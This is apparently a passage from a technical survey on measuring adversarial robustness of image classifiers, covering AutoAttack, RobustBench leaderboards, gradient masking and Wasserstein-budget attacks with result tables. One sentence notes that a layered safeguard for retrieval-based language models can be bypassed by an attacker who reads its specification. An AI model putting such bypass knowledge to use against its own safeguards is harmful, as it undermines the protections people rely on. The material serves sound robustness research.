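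The next table shows why one attack is not enough. Each row gives a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at about $8/255$.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon and co-workers | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
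| Pang and co-workers, least robust network | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |

The three gradient attacks gave nearly the same results on Mądry's network, which fits the other evidence that PGD training leaves gradients informative. On the k-Winners-Take-All network, FAB found no errors, and the random search did best.

AutoAttack can be very accurate. It reduced the accuracy of one MNIST network in the study to 93.96%, while the network's verified accuracy was 93.32%, so it missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of images. However, this network had certified training, and attacks tend to be more accurate on such networks.

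### What a fixed test can miss

AutoAttack uses the same settings for every deterministic model, so an unusual design can make all four attacks fail on some images. For randomised defences, the AutoAttack paper itself had to alter the method, by averaging gradients over 20 runs and dropping FAB. With those changes, AutoAttack found accuracy below the reported figure in all nine randomised cases, and more than 10 points below it in seven.

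RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its public leaderboard and also records the best-known accuracy when a stronger evaluation exists. Three of the four defences below use MeanSparse, an operator that makes the internal features of an already trained network sparser. The fourth adds a neural ODE block, which treats part of the network as a differential equation.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best-known accuracy | Original network, best-known |
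|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WRN-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on RaWRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block on WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse on WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |

Each addition appeared to improve the original network under AutoAttack, but the stronger evaluations found a small loss in every case. For MeanSparse, the evaluators used Auto-PGD with a smooth approximation to the new operator. For the neural ODE block, adversarial images computed on the original network were enough to reveal the loss. More search also helps. For example, the k-Winners-Take-All network in the earlier table falls from 18.5% to 7.4% with 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD.

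These cases are a reason to treat a high AutoAttack score as only a first test when a network has an added component that interferes with gradients. The score is still good evidence of robustness for an ordinary network trained with PGD. *RobustBench* invites outside researchers to submit adaptive evaluations, partly to stop new defences from adapting to AutoAttack.

### Retests from 2025 and 2026

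Recent retests have had mixed results. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image to remove adversarial changes. One compression model, Hyperprior, resisted attacks that used its own gradients but failed against attacks that used approximate gradients from a substitute. Another, CRDR, stayed accurate when it produced highly realistic reconstructions. Attacks using CRDR's true gradients were the most effective or nearly so, as expected without gradient masking. But at a radius of $16/255$ the substitute's gradients sometimes worked better, so some masking may appear at larger radii.

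*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) retested object detection defences against adversarial patches, which alter one region of an image. An adaptive attack easily bypassed the defence SAC, but PAD remained robust. The paper also rates defences with random components as relatively robust because they complicate the attack. Complicating the attack is weak evidence of real robustness, because attacks that average over the randomness have often defeated such defences.

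Safeguards for language models also need adaptive tests. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for models that answer from retrieved documents. An attacker can defeat this defence by reading its specification.

### Current accuracy on CIFAR-10

On 2 April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 73.71% at $8/255$. It is a very large network, WRN-94-16, trained with 300 million synthetic images. A smaller network from the same 2024 paper reached 71.59% with the same number of images. Mądry's network was at 44.04%, nearly 30 points behind the leader.

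All top ten entries either trained a network on at least 20 million synthetic images or added something to a network already trained on that many. Comparing leaderboard entries helps separate the effects of data, network size and training method.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Best-known accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training method, 2018 to 2022 | WRN-34-10, no additional images | 44.0% to 58.0% |
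| Additional images | WRN-70-16, same 2020 paper | 57.1% to 65.9% |
| ResNet-18 to WRN-70-16 | 100 million synthetic images, same 2021 paper | 58.5% to 66.1% |

Better training methods therefore account for about 14 points without extra data or a larger network. The best entry without additional images reaches only 58.1%, and it uses a somewhat larger network. Most of the remaining 16-point gap to the leader probably comes from data and scale, although the entries also differ in training time and other details. These improvements make the model more robust without necessarily making the inner maximisation more accurate.

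## Measured accuracy when the attacker's budget is an average

Networks trained to resist pointwise attacks lose much more accuracy when the same limit applies to an average of the perturbations instead of to each one. One CIFAR-10 network keeps 55.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at $8/255$, but at most 25.2% in the $W_2$ ball of that radius. The first attack built for the distributional threat model reduced the same network's accuracy only to 46.7%, so it missed errors on more than a fifth of the test images.

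### W-PGD as a test of trained networks

In 2023 Bai and colleagues ran 50 steps of W-PGD, their multi-step Wasserstein attack, on networks from RobustBench. W-PGD moves an image further when its loss is steeper. With cross-entropy loss, this can waste budget on images that are already misclassified. Suppose a misclassified image has a gradient norm nine times that of a correctly classified one. For $p=2$, the attack moves the misclassified image nine times as far and uses 81 times as much of the squared budget on it, without causing a new error.

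They therefore changed the loss. Their rectified version, ReDLR, equals AutoAttack's DLR loss while the prediction is correct and zero once it is wrong. A misclassified image then has a zero gradient, so W-PGD does not perturb it further and uses the budget on other images. The table gives average accuracy over the RobustBench networks.

| Attack | $\ell_\infty$ on pixels, radius $8/255$ | $\ell_2$ on pixels, radius $1/2$ |
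|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, pointwise | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| W-PGD for $W_2$, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| W-PGD for $W_2$, DLR | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| W-PGD for $W_2$, ReDLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

The $W_2$ ball contains every pointwise attack of the same radius, so the true $W_2$ accuracy in the first column cannot exceed 57.66%. W-PGD therefore missed errors with the losses that gave 61.32% and 79.00%. The ReDLR result is within this limit, but the attack could still be far from the worst case.

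Bai and colleagues' fast accuracy bounds can't settle how far accuracy falls when the attacker's budget is an average. Their lower bound assumes that each new error requires an average rise in loss, but an attacker who picks images already near the decision boundary needs a smaller rise. The bound is therefore safe only if attacks within the budget rarely succeed, which is false at $8/255$.

They also tried a slower version of the lower bound, which uses the loss after 5 or 50 steps of W-PGD instead of the first-order estimate. Since W-PGD can only underestimate the worst-case loss, this version can overestimate the worst-case accuracy.

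### Finding nearby errors, then dividing the mass

Le and colleagues split the attack into a search and an allocation. The search treats each correctly classified image separately:

1. Pick the wrong labels with the highest scores: three for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 and ten for ImageNet.
2. For each of them, take up to 16 signed steps of $\varepsilon/4$ that raise its score relative to the true label's.
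3. When the prediction becomes wrong, stop and bisect eight times between the last correct point and the first wrong one.
4. Keep the nearest error found for any label.

The search does not project back into a ball, since an image may exceed $\varepsilon$ if others stay below it.

The second stage decides which images to move. Let $Z_i$ contain image $i$ and the candidate errors found for it, and let $w_{i,z}$ be the mass that the attacker sends from image $i$ to candidate $z$. For $N$ test images and finite $p$, the attacker solves

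$$\max_{w\ge0}\;\sum_{i}\sum_{z\in Z_i}w_{i,z}\,\mathbf 1[z\text{ is misclassified}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{z\in Z_i}w_{i,z}=\frac1N,\quad\sum_{i}\sum_{z\in Z_i}w_{i,z}\,d(x_i,z)^p\le\varepsilon^p.$$

Standard solvers handle this linear program quickly. It maximises the error count directly, so gradients and surrogate losses matter only in the search for candidates. With one candidate per image, the attacker flips images from nearest to farthest until the budget runs out. For $p=\infty$, the attacker flips every image that has a candidate within $\varepsilon$.

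Take three equally weighted points at distances 0.5, 0.9 and 3.0 from their nearest errors, with a radius of 1.

| Ball | Cost of flipping the two near points | Budget left | Mass moved from the far point | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_\infty$ | Both are within 1 | None to share | 0 | 66.7% |
| $W_2$ | $(0.25+0.81)/3=0.353$ | 0.647 | $0.647/9=0.072$ | 73.9% |
| $W_1$ | $(0.5+0.9)/3=0.467$ | 0.533 | $0.533/3=0.178$ | 84.4% |

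Splitting the far point matters here, but not on a real test set of 10,000 images. For $N$ images, the program has an optimal solution with at most $N+1$ destinations, so at most one image needs to be split.

The larger benefit is that the program uses none of the budget on failed attempts. Suppose a direct attack moves the far point by 1.5 without causing an error. This uses $2.25/3=0.75$ of the budget, and the remaining 0.25 is enough to flip the nearest point but not also the second. The error rate is then 33.3%, less than half the true worst case. Bisection also removes the unnecessary distance that an image travels beyond the boundary.

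### Results on ResNet-18 and 17 other networks

Le and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 84.59%, at a radius of $8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

| Ball | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $W_\infty$ | AutoAttack | 55.54% |
| $W_\infty$ | Two-stage attack | 58.54% |
| $W_2$ | Direct W-PGD | 46.71% |
| $W_2$ | Two-stage attack, with candidates from W-PGD | 31.42% |
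| $W_2$ | Two-stage attack, with candidates from AutoAttack | 34.96% |
| $W_2$ | Two-stage attack | 25.19% |
| $W_1$ | Two-stage attack | 12.89% |

Most of the improvement over direct W-PGD came from running W-PGD at $4\varepsilon$ as well as $\varepsilon$, bisecting its results and solving the linear program, which together lowered accuracy by 15.3 points. Replacing W-PGD with the new search lowered it by another 6.2 points. AutoAttack's candidates did worse under $W_2$, even though they took 104 minutes instead of 4, probably because AutoAttack mostly looks for any error inside a ball, while an attacker with an average budget needs the nearest error.

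The 25.19% is still an upper bound on the true accuracy. In the $W_\infty$ ball, the new search missed errors that AutoAttack found, so adding AutoAttack's candidates to the same linear program might also lower the $W_2$ figure.

The full comparison covers 18 networks. The means below, for direct W-PGD and for all 18 networks, are calculated from Le and colleagues' results for each network.

| Dataset and radius | Networks | Direct W-PGD, $W_2$ | Two-stage, $W_2$ | Two-stage, $W_1$ |
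|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $8/255$ | 10 | 45.6% | 29.5% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-100, $8/255$ | 4 | 23.2% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, $4/255$ | 4 | 35.1% | 17.7% | 8.8% |
| All | 18 | 38.3% | 22.4% | 12.6% |

One of the CIFAR-10 networks is undefended and scores zero under $W_2$ with either attack, which slightly lowers the means. On each of the other 17 networks, the two-stage attack beat direct W-PGD under $W_2$ by more than ten points.

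Networks' rankings under pointwise attack only partly carry over to $W_2$ attack. In Bai and colleagues' results at $8/255$, the network with the highest pointwise accuracy, 70.7%, came third under $W_2$ with 55.2%. The network that came first under $W_2$ had 59.3% accuracy there and 66.1% under pointwise attack. W-PGD's errors could produce such reversals, but they also appear under the stronger attack. Among Le and colleagues' ten CIFAR-10 networks, one by Xu and co-workers ranked sixth under pointwise attack and second under $W_2$.

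### Fine-tuning for the $W_2$ ball

To test whether training can close the gap, Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, took five networks that already resisted pointwise attacks and trained them for up to 20 more epochs. They adapted TRADES by letting the attacker search a $W_2$ ball. The attacker maximises ReDLR, but the learner minimises cross-entropy, because ReDLR is flat on misclassified images and so gives the network no gradient for correcting them.

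The $W_2$ budget applies to the whole training set, whereas training sees one batch at a time. Their solution is to give each batch $B$ its own budget,

$$\delta_B=\delta\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon},$$

where $\Upsilon_B$ is the root mean square gradient norm in the batch and $\Upsilon$ is the same quantity for the training set, estimated from a random tenth of it. If two batches have values of 6 and 8, then $\Upsilon=\sqrt{50}$, and a total budget of $8/255$ gives them about $6.8/255$ and $9.1/255$. The mean of the squared budgets is still $(8/255)^2$, so the combined attack stays within the $W_2$ ball as long as the parameters don't change between batches.

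The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after fine-tuning, for the best configuration tried on each network.

| Original network | Clean | Pointwise, 20-step PGD | $W_2$, 20-step W-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and co-workers (TRADES) | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| Chen and Lee | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| Gowal and co-workers | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
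| Cui and co-workers | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
| Wang and co-workers | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

$W_2$ accuracy rose on all five networks, by between 1.15 and 9.66 points, and clean accuracy fell on all five. Pointwise robustness fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points on three networks, although Bai and colleagues write in the abstract that the method maintains it. They attribute the decline to the data, since those three networks had trained on large additional datasets and the fine-tuning used only original CIFAR-10 images. They suggest that training from scratch on a combined pointwise and $W_2$ objective might avoid the decline, but this would take much more computation.

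The gains may also be smaller than they look. W-PGD was used for both training and testing, and the two-stage attack reduced the original network by Wang and co-workers to 34.7% accuracy, over 17 points below its accuracy under W-PGD. An improvement of 3.8 points under W-PGD could mean only that the network has become harder for W-PGD to search. Pointwise accuracy also rose on the first two networks, so some of the benefit may come from extra training itself. Fine-tuning with ordinary TRADES for the same number of epochs would separate the effect of extra training from that of training with W-PGD.

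### Can an average budget change the true class?

An average budget lets the attacker alter a few images beyond recognition. The transport cost keeps every label fixed, so if the attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the model is marked wrong for answering "dog". Every image is within 0.5 of uniform mid-grey in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A $W_1$ attacker with a radius of $8/255$ can therefore turn at least 6.3% of images grey, and a $W_2$ attacker with the same radius can turn at least 0.4% grey.

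This is a serious objection to $W_1$ accuracy, but it explains little of the measured fall under $W_2$. The two-stage search takes 16 steps of $\varepsilon/4$, so it never moves a CIFAR-10 pixel by more than $32/255$, far less than the 0.5 that the grey image can require. The budget limits the typical change further. On the ResNet-18, the $W_2$ attack flipped 59.4% of test images, so the mean squared distance those images moved is at most $\varepsilon^2/0.594$, and the root mean square is at most $10.4/255$.

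About a third of all test images moved further than $8/255$, and for those the same calculation gives at most $13.9/255$. Changes of that size may alter the true class of a few low-contrast photographs, but probably not of most. People would have to look at the attacked images to settle this. The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to pointwise attacks.

The same radius also allows a stronger attack under $W_2$ than under the pointwise budget. In the three-point example, a $W_2$ radius of 0.59 is enough for the 66.7% error rate that the pointwise attacker reaches with a radius of 1. Bai and colleagues say that smaller radii suit the stronger $W_2$ attack, but the right conversion depends on the network. Interpolating between their results gives the $W_2$ radius at which W-PGD matches the pointwise accuracy at $8/255$ as about $6.6/255$ for Engstrom2019Robustness and about $4.7/255$ for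 the pointwise leader. The fall from 55.5% to 25.2% therefore measures the effect of giving the attacker more freedom, and it doesn't show that the pointwise figure was wrong.

### Average budgets as a model of distribution shift

The case for an average budget is stronger when there is no attacker. Bai and colleagues connect this kind of budget to Knightian uncertainty, the economist's term for not knowing the right probability distribution, and to performance on data from a changed source. Such changes rarely affect every input equally. If a faulty camera brightens a tenth of the images by $25/255$, the $W_\infty$ distance from the old data is $25/255$, so a pointwise ball of radius $8/255$ excludes the change. The $W_2$ distance is $25/(255\sqrt{10})\approx7.9/255$, which is just inside a $W_2$ ball of the same radius.

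The true worst-case accuracy over that ball would be a guaranteed minimum for the faulty camera. An attack gives only an upper bound on that minimum, so the camera's accuracy could fall below the measured 25.2%. As a forecast, however, 25.2% is likely to be far too pessimistic, because a camera fault does not move each image towards its nearest error.

Many natural shifts fall outside the ball, for the same reasons that a small ball around the training sample misses the true distribution. Bai and colleagues leave tests on data from changed sources to future work. Until someone runs such tests, higher $W_2$ accuracy is weak evidence that a network will perform better with a new camera or in different weather.
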